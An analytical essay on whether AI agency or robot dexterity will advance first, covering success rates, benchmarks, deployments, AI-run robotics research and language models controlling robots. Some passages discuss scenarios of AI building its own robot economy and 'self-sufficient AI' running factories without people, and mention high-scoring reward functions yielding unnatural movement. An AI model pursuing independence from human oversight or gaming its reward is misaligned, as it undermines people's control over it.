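凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line ran. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 99%. It also matters whether an attempt means one bracket or a full container. If each bracket has a 96% chance of success, the robot will fill a ten-bracket container without an error only about two-thirds of the time.

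### What success rate makes a robot pay

At 96% success, a robot that makes 300 attempts in a shift fails 12 times. Somebody has to pick up the dropped bracket or restart the robot, and whether the robot saves money depends on how long that takes. It pays when

f × m < t − r

Here f is the failure rate, m is the staff time needed to clear a failure, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and r is the robot's cost per attempt, converted into paid staff time.

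Suppose staff cost $30 an hour and a person takes 30 seconds per bracket. The robot costs $90,000 and works 500 shifts a year for three years, which comes to $60 a shift, ignoring maintenance and power. At 300 attempts a shift, each attempt costs 20 cents, the same as 24 seconds of staff time. The robot therefore saves the cost of six seconds of staff time per attempt, before counting the cost of dealing with its failures.

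| Staff time lost per failure | Highest failure rate at which the robot pays |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20% |
| 2 minutes | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 2% |
| 20 minutes (ten people wait two minutes) | 0.5% |

A 96% success rate might be enough if one person can quickly fix each failure, but it might be far too low if a dropped part stops the line. The worst failures are the ones nobody notices, because a wrong bracket that ends up in a finished car could take hours to fix.

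Speed also changes the answer. If the same robot made 600 attempts in a shift, each attempt would cost the equivalent of 12 seconds of staff time, and the robot could still pay for itself if it failed 15% of the time and each failure took two minutes to repair. Rivière and Denain found that robots usually take 3 to 10 times as long as people but don't consider speed the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer hours also lower the cost per attempt.

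One person can look after several robots. If each robot needs twelve two-minute repairs in an eight-hour shift, it takes up 24 minutes of a worker's time, so one worker could in principle cover 20 robots. The actual number would be lower because robots sometimes fail at the same time and the worker has to walk between them. Amazon's Vulcan uses this arrangement in warehouses. The arm works in an area without people and signals for help with the rare item it can't handle.

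Companies can also begin with tasks where failure does almost no harm, such as picking up toys, since a toy the robot misses just stays on the floor. Kyle Vogt, founder of The Bot Company, thinks home robots should start with this task because 90–95% reliability is enough for it but not for laundry, according to the research firm Sacra.

### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders find much lower success rates when they choose the tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The AI Index also found that digital agents failed roughly one attempt in three. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how far robots are behind.

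The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, based on a Stanford benchmark, tested robots on 50 long household tasks in simulated homes, where they had to move between rooms and use both arms. The winning policy earned 26% of the available points, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Long tasks are especially hard because errors accumulate, as they do for digital agents.

Simulation lets researchers test every policy under the same conditions, but it only approximates friction and contact. Testing on real robots is expensive because people must supply the machines and put every object back after each attempt. RoboArena reduces the cost by having volunteers compare two policies at a time, then ranking all the policies the way chess players are ranked. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this method also makes it harder to tune a policy to the test.

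*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams have gamed the rankings anyway, volunteering to judge policies but often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished. Rankings also show only which policy is better, and the best of a weak group may still be too unreliable to use.

Holson's challenges fall between an outside test and a demonstration. He chose the tasks without knowing who would attempt them, but Physical Intelligence trained for each one and ran its own trials.

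### Demonstrations, trials and paid work

How far to trust a success rate depends a lot on the amount of work behind it. Three of the figures below come from Rivière and Denain's survey for Epoch AI.

| Company | Work | Amount | Success rate | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Turning and moving packages | One hour | About 95% | Company demonstration |
| DYNA Robotics | Folding napkins | More than 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% | Company demonstration |
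| Sunday | Folding clothes | 785 garments | 99.1% | Company test in unfamiliar homes |
| Google DeepMind and Apptronik | Sorting car parts | Undisclosed | 96% | Trial on production lines |
| DYNA Robotics | Folding towels | More than 200,000 in three months | 99% | Paid work for ten clients |

DYNA's towels are the strongest evidence here because the results had to be acceptable to customers. They are also the easiest items, since towels are flat and nearly identical. Across ten clients, 200,000 towels in three months averages about 220 per client per day, of which perhaps two were not good enough. The napkin run is less impressive for speed. It averaged one napkin every 100 seconds, so the reported 60% of human speed implies that a person needs a minute per napkin.

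Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026, using the best robot they could find for each.

| Stage | Handling objects | Moving around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | None |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
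| Pilot | None | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items | Inspecting sites under water |

Only one of the 11 handling tasks was in commercial use, while all three navigation tasks had at least reached the pilot stage. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking probably succeeds more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The ratings are now ten months old. Sunday's test would strengthen the case for laundry, but nothing comparable has appeared for cooking or furniture.

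Amazon has deployed more than a million robots, by far the largest number in the survey. Most have little autonomy, so the number of robots deployed is a poor measure of dexterity.

Humanoids do much less paid work. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic containers for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. At one container every 30 seconds, a person working full-time would move that many in about five months. The tracker puts the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot ahead in robots shipped, but shipped robots may go to laboratories or shows rather than paid work.

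Carmakers are still mostly testing humanoid robots. BMW expanded its trials at Spartanburg and Leipzig this summer, according to eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Human workers are still faster than the robots, Carscoops reported in August in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In Koetsier's *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), the president of Hexagon Robotics discussed a plan to go from pilots to 1,000 of its Aeon humanoids.

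Homes may get specialized machines first. Sacra reports that Weave's Isaac 0, a stationary robot that folds laundry, is already shipping to homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for $7,999. Sunday planned to place its Memo robot with families this fall.

### Whether scaling will keep working

In 2023, Lambert expected scaling laws to hold when developers collected more data on a particular task, but thought that moving a robot to a new environment would be much harder than getting a language model to switch languages. It seemed to him almost like changing the vocabulary and expecting the same laws to apply.

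Later results count against part of this. Physical Intelligence's robots worked in new homes in 2025, and Sunday's robots needed no extra data for each new home. Broad pretraining seems to solve much of the problem of working in new rooms, at least for familiar kinds of work. Sunday's tests also count against the idea that scaling had stalled, because the second half of the pretraining data brought some benefit, even allowing for the doubtful last point.

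Companies are also spending heavily to reduce the data shortage. Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin where humanoids collect training data for its work with Google DeepMind (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to turn real scenes into thousands of simulated practice runs and to suggest why attempts had failed. A robot company can therefore get more practice out of each recording than it could in 2023.

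Lambert was most interested in whether a robot trained on one set of tasks could do something entirely different in a new environment, and his doubt about this still stands. Folding shirts with a different robot is a step toward that, but replacing a car's fuel pump after training on laundry would be a much bigger one. Language models improved at thousands of tasks at once because the web contained examples of nearly all of them. Robot companies have so far reached high reliability one task at a time, which suggests that progress will depend on how many tasks they have the resources to work on.

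Rivière and Denain describe a view that factories have already divided their work between specialized machines and people doing mainly cognitive tasks, so better robot hands would help much in only a few places. The opposing view is that a robot that learned new jobs cheaply could serve small firms that can't justify a custom production line. Construction probably has more to gain than either factories or these small firms, because it is short of skilled workers and its productivity has barely grown in decades. But a building site changes every day, so a robot there would need to handle both unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar tasks.

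## Whether progress on one skill brings the other

Robot companies add skills only as fast as their engineers can collect data, run trials and fix faults. If AI agents could take over that engineering, progress in long-horizon agency might bring dexterity soon afterward, and it would matter little which skill machines learned first. Dexterity alone may not be enough for long physical tasks, because a robot with excellent hands still can't repair a car if it forgets which parts it has removed.

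### From automated research to a robot economy

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems surpass human experts by the end of 2027 and then design robots faster than any human team could. The remaining delays come from buying equipment, building the machines and shipping them. Companies start with existing factories. The US makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario projects a million robots a month by the middle of 2028.

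Even at that rate, replacing most manual workers would take years. The US has roughly 160 million workers, and by Dingel and Neiman's count about 63% of them, or 100 million, have jobs they couldn't do from home. At a steady million robots a month, building one for each of these workers would take more than eight years. If output doubled every year, it would take a little over three.

The research organization Forethought thinks physical industry could grow about that fast. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Second, robots replace the workers, and a fully automated set of factories using today's physical technology could build a copy of itself about once a year. Third comes nanotechnology. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and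 MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar rate by a different method. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year instead of every few decades.

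These rates apply to an economy that already has capable robots. The essay in AI Frontiers also argues that AI able to do cognitive work could do physical work too, because the machinery it needs is relatively straightforward to build. Most of the disagreement is about this move from cognitive to physical work.

*AI 2027* replies to a common objection that research will run short of computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, says that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms. The equivalent claim in robotics would be that smarter researchers learn more from each hour of robot time.

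### Experiments on real robots

Inference Magazine objects that feedback is slower and more expensive in robotics research. A developer can test a better AI researcher entirely on a computer, but has to test a better robot policy on a robot. Fast progress on AI researchers therefore doesn't guarantee fast progress on robots.

Erdil expects a similar limit in ordinary AI research, where more thinking would soon stop helping without more computing power and data. He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubles. But he calls his arguments "not very strong," and thinks that if they are wrong, such a speedup is about as likely as not. His business partner Besiroglu told Patel that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution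 a "horsepower explosion," because law, finance, transportation and farming all had to change as well.

As a rough estimate, if robot research followed Cotra's formula for AI research, with robot time in place of computing power, ten times as much research labor would make it only about three times as fast.

AI agents have now run some of this research themselves. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to eight two-armed robots. With human feedback, the agents first wrote software to reset the scene after each attempt and judge whether it had succeeded. They then worked alone, reading papers, changing the training code and testing the results. Their policies succeeded 99% of the time at jobs such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, although the robot could retry up to eight times in each trial. Notes from the pin task also helped agents learn to fit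 graphics chips into a circuit board.

All three agents in the comparison learned to push a block into place in simulation by writing control rules, but two of them failed in the real world, where friction and motion varied between trials. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for block pushing from five hours to about two, but raised the total robot time from five hours to about 16. The agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, and the robots stood idle for longer.

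Agents seem to speed up robot programming. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, completed a set of tasks with a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had less than a year earlier. However, the human teams were Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise, and the tasks did not require hands.

### Rewards, simulators and training data

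To train a robot by reinforcement learning, engineers have to write a reward function, the program that scores each attempt. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits a system called Eureka with the basic method for automating this step. A language model writes the reward function, trains a policy with it and revises the code based on the results.

Newer systems can beat human engineers at writing reward functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes one called InterEvolve, whose reward functions led to 86.5% success on eight families of humanoid tasks, compared with 18% for a reward function written by people. But a high score doesn't always mean good movement. In another study in the survey, nine walking and crawling policies scored above 75% of a reference level, and human raters judged all nine unnatural.

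Agents can also produce training data, which may be their most useful contribution. In a system called PyRUA-DataFarm, a coding agent used one recording of the real robot to rebuild a task in simulation and wrote a program to perform it. A video model then made the simulated attempts look like real footage. Policies trained on 100 such episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials across five two-armed tasks, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated episodes. With a different tablecloth and lighting color, the scores fell to 87 and 46, respectively.

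This is good evidence that better agents can reduce the shortage of robot data, at least for tasks that simulators reproduce well. But the data may cost more than teleoperation. After a setup cost of about $21 per task, each episode cost 80 cents. If an episode lasts one minute, that is $48 per hour of data, compared with the $20 an hour that a teleoperator might cost. So far the main gains are in variety and quality, though the price should fall as AI gets cheaper.

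Automated training still depends on the simulator and on knowing which attempts succeeded. In a test of HARBOR, agents built the whole training setup for four real-robot tasks. Policies trained in one simulator succeeded in at most two of ten trials per task, while policies trained in three other simulators succeeded in four to nine. The best of 13 AI judges that assessed robots handling objects had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. An agent that relies on such a judge will sometimes train a robot on failed attempts that the judge marked as successes.

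Li, Luo and colleagues cite an October 2026 review that found no independently verified case of recursive self-improvement in robotics. Agents have automated much of the work on particular tasks, but nobody has yet shown that each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

### New hands and the factories to make them

Better software also wouldn't change the hardware in robots' hands. Inference Magazine describes research funded by ARIA, a British government agency, into sensitive artificial skin and replacements for electric motors. One design stacks layers of liquid droplets that squeeze together when a current passes through them. AI could suggest materials or decide where to put sensors, but somebody would still have to make the part and test how it wears.

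Those tests take time however clever the designer is. Checking that a hand survives a month of hard use takes a month, unless engineers find a reliable way to speed up the wear. A company could test 50 designs at once, but ten rounds of testing, each building on the last, would take ten months. According to Inference Magazine's essay, very good AI would need fewer rounds, and the main uncertainty is the quality of physics simulations.

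This objection applies mainly to jobs that current hands can't do. Teleoperation has shown that existing robots can physically do many jobs when controlled well, so much of the gain could come before new hands are developed. Even then, companies can copy software almost instantly but have to build each robot from real components, as Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up*. *AI 2027* allows for this by counting robots per month. Its forecast is aggressive because it gives companies only months to redesign products, convert factories and find suppliers.

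### Language models at the controls

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay suggested that a sufficiently capable AI should be able to learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours, since people can do so by teleoperation. The AI would need a connection to the robot but no new learning algorithm, so much of the research could be skipped.

As recently as July, language models were bad at steering robot arms. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had them move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, rarely succeeded. Giving it a cursor that it could place on the camera image to identify an object and measure its distance raised its success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%, so much of its trouble came from judging where things were.

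GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, surprised roboticists. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm and briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialist models. Trials described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) showed that it was still weak at precise work. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did better in tests by the robotics company XDOF, covered in 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

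The broadest recent test is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

| Test | Robot | Model | Success |
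|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks (Berman and colleagues) | Simulated arm | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.5% |
| Putting a block in a bowl (机器之心) | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Fitting a puzzle piece (机器之心) | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| 16 two-armed tasks (量子位) | Real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| The same 16 tasks (量子位) | Real arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Ten household and industrial tasks (Artificial Analysis) | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 |

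Thirty of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes came from three tasks it performed perfectly: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Specialist robot models already handle laundry well, so general ability hasn't yet replaced training on the specific task.

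It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better agency. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found that better programmers were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This would be expected if the skills carried over, since the models control robots by writing code. But the newest leading models were far above the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten.

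Between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average coding percentile rose by 20 points and the robot rating by 70. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose by only seven points, but the robot rating rose by 317. Playground suspects that AI companies have started training their models specifically to use robots. If so, general progress gave language models a good start in robotics, but the latest jump came from working on robotics directly.

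If language models become good robot operators, the skill could spread quickly. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) notes that existing robots might need no new sensors or chips, since a model running in a data center could control any robot with an internet connection. A software update could then improve many different machines at once.

### What the simulations leave out

A simulator can pause while the model computes its next command. In Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of humanoid movement took 250 requests to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulated robot was paused for most of the nearly three hours this took, whereas a real one would have fallen over. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one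 every two and a half to five seconds. A separate fast controller can handle balance, and a fixed arm can wait for its next command, but neither makes the model fast enough to catch a slipping glass.

Mistakes also do less harm in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model on 12 benchmarks and let it take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On one benchmark this roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because it could notice failures and try again. Extra steps were harder to use this way on real robots because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time. The model had also studied successful demonstrations before the simulated tests, but for real robots these were often expensive or unavailable.

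The scoring can also be wrong. An audit cited by Li, Luo and colleagues found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks. Because of one bug, a benchmark counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin.

On real robots, Playground found that the top language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. That would pay someone earning $30 an hour for almost four hours. If the pace of progress since September continues for a year, Playground projects that nine in ten of these tasks will be completed, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it projects about a quarter of these tasks. The faster projection relies on less than three months of data, much of it from two models released eight days apart, so it deserves much less confidence than the current cost.

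### Robots that lose track of the job

Weak agency also limits robots, even those that need little dexterity. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real settings, put language models in charge of an office robot based on a vacuum cleaner and asked them to deliver butter. *LLM robots can't pass butter* (2025) reports that the best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The robot had no hands, so poor grip can't explain the difference.

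Berman and colleagues found something similar with a real robot dog. A trained controller handled the walking, but no language model completed even one lap of the office hallways. Some missed a turn, while others acted as if they had turned when they hadn't and set off in the wrong direction. Poor vision explains part of this. But in a related simulated test where the models planned a route from a map, without a camera, neither of two strong models completed the longer course even after 20 practice runs.

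The same weakness affects household jobs that do need hands. GPT-6 Astra sometimes left a refrigerator open after finishing the step that required it, and often failed to identify which part of a task remained. Among the 12 benchmarks, it did worst on long household tasks and long-distance navigation. A better gripper would not fix these failures, because they come from losing track of a plan.

A robot that notices mistakes can manage with less precise hands. Suppose a repair has ten handling steps and the robot succeeds at each one 90% of the time.

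| What the robot does after a failed step | Chance of finishing the repair |
|---|---|
| Never notices | 35% |
| Notices half of failures and retries once | 57% |
| Notices every failure and retries once | 90% |

Success at the whole repair rises from 35% to 90% with no change in dexterity. A robot's success rate therefore partly measures agency, especially in trials that allow many retries, and better agents could make today's robots more useful fairly quickly. But retrying only works when a failure can be undone, and some failures, such as stripping the head of a bolt, make the job harder.

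A language model can make the robot it supervises perform better or worse. Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace the movements that a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed. On familiar tasks, the robot did worse with any of the language models than with the VLA model alone. But Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts at three new tasks that the VLA model could never finish. Robot companies struggle most with unfamiliar tasks, so better agency would help them most there.

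### People as hands for AI

In Forethought's first stage, AI needs no robots. It could watch through a worker's camera and tell the worker what to do next, much as a garage might have inexperienced staff follow diagnostic software.

This could raise output considerably. If AI took over the garage mechanic's three daily hours of diagnosis and paperwork, leaving all eight for using tools, the mechanic could do 1.6 times as many repairs. If a quarter of the tool time currently goes to mistaken repairs, and AI prevented all of those too, the mechanic could do 2.1 times as many useful repairs. Reaching Forethought's tenfold increase would also take better machinery or redesigned work. An increase that large seems more plausible in a factory than in a hospital, where a nurse still needs a certain amount of time to wash each patient.

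The 1.85-fold limit on output at an elasticity of 0.5 assumes that physical work stays the same. If AI direction doubled what each manual worker got done, the limit would double to 3.7, and a tenfold gain would raise it to 18.5. Displaced office workers who moved into manual jobs would also need less training if an AI guided them.

Some skills would remain hard to pass on. An experienced mechanic can feel when a rusted bolt is about to snap, and instructions through an earpiece can't teach that in a day. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate such tacit knowledge, among other subjects, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* They discuss "self-sufficient AI," meaning AI that runs its own mines, factories and robots with no mental or physical help from people. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, and Lee thinks it might never happen.

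An economy in which AI directs human workers would not be self-sufficient in that sense, and it would be far from fully automated, since people would still do much of the paid work. Dexterity would temporarily stop being the tightest limit on output, but machines would still lack it. Growth would eventually slow because the number of human workers is limited.

This stage could produce training data that helps end it. If 440,000 people wore cameras at work full-time for a year, they would record about 100,000 years of video, equal to Goldberg's whole data gap. The recordings would show skilled and unskilled people handling objects in thousands of jobs, including their mistakes. Workers would also have to wear sensors to record force and finger positions, and many might refuse to help train their replacements.

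## Observations that would tell the two views apart

Better agents may soon lead to better robots, or they may take over office work while robots remain clumsy for decades. In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett each said what would change their minds or count as real progress. They chose these tests before the agents and robots of 2026 existed, so the results are more informative than explanations offered afterward.

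| Test | Who named it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing unfamiliar games competently | Erdil | Passed for small puzzle games |
| Finishing a newly released commercial game | Besiroglu | Open |
| A clear, fast trend on a trusted test of agency | Erdil | The trend is fast, but trust is disputed |
| $500 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI | Besiroglu | Almost certainly not reached |
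| Assembling IKEA furniture | Barnett | Far off when last surveyed, in February |

### Unfamiliar games

Erdil chose video games as a test because they separate agency from knowledge. Claude's training data included many guides to *Pokémon Red*, but it still got stuck. In his debate with Barnett, Erdil said that a sudden improvement at existing *Pokémon* games would be some evidence, but that competence at a game that has no guides would persuade him more than fast revenue growth. Besiroglu described a stricter test to Patel, in which a model would have to download an arbitrary game from the online store Steam and play it to the end. Ideally, the game would have come out after the model's training data ended.

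Models have since become good at well-known games. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, nearly the same game as the one Claude got stuck in, with the help of software that read parts of the map for it. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions *Pokémon* among the demonstrations at that model's launch in September, and the best models now usually win *Slay the Spire*. But because players have written about all these games online, the games don't test what a model does without a guide.

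ARC-AGI-3 comes closer. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded that score with what it calls a provider adapter. It recorded 62.7% with its standard software for connecting models to the games, as EconoTimes reported in October.

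The same model's scores differ by 37 points depending on the software around it, so any test of agency also tests that software. The higher score is more relevant to automation because an employer would use whatever software works best, though the lower one is probably fairer for comparing models. Either score is hard to reconcile with Erdil's complaint in early 2025 that models blundered as soon as they had to act on what they knew.

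Besiroglu's test is harder, because a commercial game can take a person 40 hours and adds menus, moving scenes and a story. An Epoch AI benchmark tests sustained play with *Earthborne Rangers*, a cooperative card game with a long campaign. But the game came out in 2023, so a model's training data may include the rules and years of discussion about them.

### A trend that skeptics would trust

Erdil wanted a clear and rapid trend on a measure of agency that he trusted. METR's time horizons show a rapid trend, but he had already dismissed METR's tasks as too neat.

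Part of his distrust came from small puzzles that the writer Colin Fraser had set for language models. In one, a folder held 16 numbered files, exactly one of which contained a password, and each command cost a dollar. The model learned that if any file was empty, so were all the files with lower numbers. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but even models trained to reason opened files at random. In another, a model could pay a dollar per file to search ten files for a password worth three dollars. The models usually played, although the sensible choice was not to.

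Neither puzzle takes long or requires much memory, so Erdil concluded that poor agency was a separate weakness from losing track of a long conversation. He also expected developers to fix models' failures on each published puzzle without fixing the underlying weakness. That is a good reason to prefer tests with a regular supply of new material, such as the new games that come out every week, because a model can learn the answer to a puzzle once it is famous.

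The open-ended tasks in METR's November update show progress in judgment, but nobody could fit a doubling time to it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations of AI, a task on which every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." METR still found none of the designs good enough to use. There are only a few such tasks, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify."

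Barnett instead told Erdil that the main thing limiting the value of AI was probably its inability to keep a coherent picture of a situation over a few hours of conversation. Erdil agreed that fixing this could be worth trillions of dollars a year in revenue. Latent.Space's early testers found that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread of work. If that holds up in ordinary use, developers have removed much of Barnett's obstacle, but the trillions in revenue haven't followed. Firms may need more time to adopt the technology, or coherence may have been one obstacle among many, as Erdil generally suspects of any ability that people call the last one missing.

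### Revenue and furniture

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark, since customers have to pay. Erdil said OpenAI's growth was his most informative surprise. In late 2023 he expected the leading AI companies to earn perhaps $30 billion to $100 billion a year after a decade. By 2025 he thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029, and he had moved his automation forecast earlier.

Besiroglu's threshold was much higher. He gave OpenAI perhaps a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion a year and said that reaching that figure would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Erdil expected the company to earn about $12 billion in 2025. A tenfold increase would bring it to only $120 billion in 2026. If revenue tripled every year, as it recently had by Erdil's figures, it would pass $500 billion in 2029.

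That sum would still be only 2.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion valuation of all remote work. It would also be weak evidence about dexterity. It would be only partial evidence about agency, because companies might pay a great deal for agents that people have to supervise all day.

Barnett's furniture test is the only one of the five that requires hands. He chose it because most adults can put together an IKEA kit, with little difference in skill between them, while a factory robot can't. The test needs a stricter definition, though. In 2018 engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but they had programmed the steps for that chair in advance. Barnett described a general ability, so a fair trial would use a kit that an outsider picked and the robot's developers had never seen. In February, Rivière and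 Denain found no robot close to that.

A robot could fail this test by losing track of the plan, so failure alone would not show that dexterity is the problem.

Erdil and Barnett gave their dates before most of these results, so those dates don't show how either would judge them. Some forecasters have publicly changed their minds. In January 2026, Cotra gave about a 20% chance that the best 50% horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra had called that forecast much too conservative, and METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Patel also moved toward earlier dates in November. Cotra and Patel were both responding to evidence about digital work. So far, Holson is the only prominent person whom a comparable result has persuaded to expect dexterous robots sooner. He shortened his estimate for useful home robots after robots completed challenges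 he had set.

### Task length as a common scale

Forecasters can't tell which skill is further behind, or whether the gap is closing, by comparing success at a game with failure to build a bookcase. They need to measure both skills in the same units. The obvious candidate is the time a human takes to do the task, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied to nine existing benchmarks.

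METR based its horizons on published scores. It estimated how long each task would take a person and fitted the same S-shaped curve it uses for software. Where a benchmark had only an overall percentage, METR assumed success fell with task length as steeply as on software tasks, then found the horizon that would produce that percentage.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
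|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests, science questions | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer by sight | 40–100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated from driving data | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Length barely affects success | None estimated |

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But all the benchmarks in the set are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily improve on them. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that the benchmarks barely test.

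In 2025, AI systems' weakness at using computers looked a little like clumsiness. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures on their benchmark of everyday computer tasks and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Models often described the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, people completed about 73% of OSWorld tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%.

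METR had no other domain with horizons as short as those for computer use, so it couldn't tell whether lagging domains tend to catch up. Computer use has since improved a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. OSWorld 2.0 contains different tasks from the original OSWorld, so the scores can't be used to calculate a doubling time. They do suggest that a gap between knowing what to do and doing it precisely can close within two years, at least where software can practice millions of clicks for almost nothing. This may not carry over to robots, which practice more slowly and break things.

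### Why length fits manual work badly

A time horizon is only meaningful if longer tasks are harder. METR checked this by measuring how much the odds of success fall when task length doubles. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the odds fell by less than a factor of 1.28 for most models.

METR tested a small model on 3,000 video questions and found that the length of footage needed for the answer barely predicted its success. Each doubling in length cut the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR's explanation is that a longer clip does not add steps to the question. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming, the price of a job also had no significant relationship with the success of OpenAI's o1 model.

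Task length probably doesn't predict difficulty in manual work. An hour of walking consists of thousands of nearly identical steps, and a robot can correct a bad step with the next one. Reaching behind an engine to release a hidden clip takes ten seconds, but the position, angle and force all have to be right at once. Suppose a robot completes 95% of hour-long walks and releases 20% of clips. METR's formula, which estimates success rate from task length, would fit these results with a curve that rises with length and crosses 50% at about a minute. It would therefore predict that the robot fails more often on shorter tasks.

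A task's length matters in a job such as assembling a bookcase, where a mistake in the third step can spoil the tenth. But in such a job, length mainly measures how well the robot keeps track of a plan. A time horizon for robots would therefore mix agency into a measure meant for dexterity.

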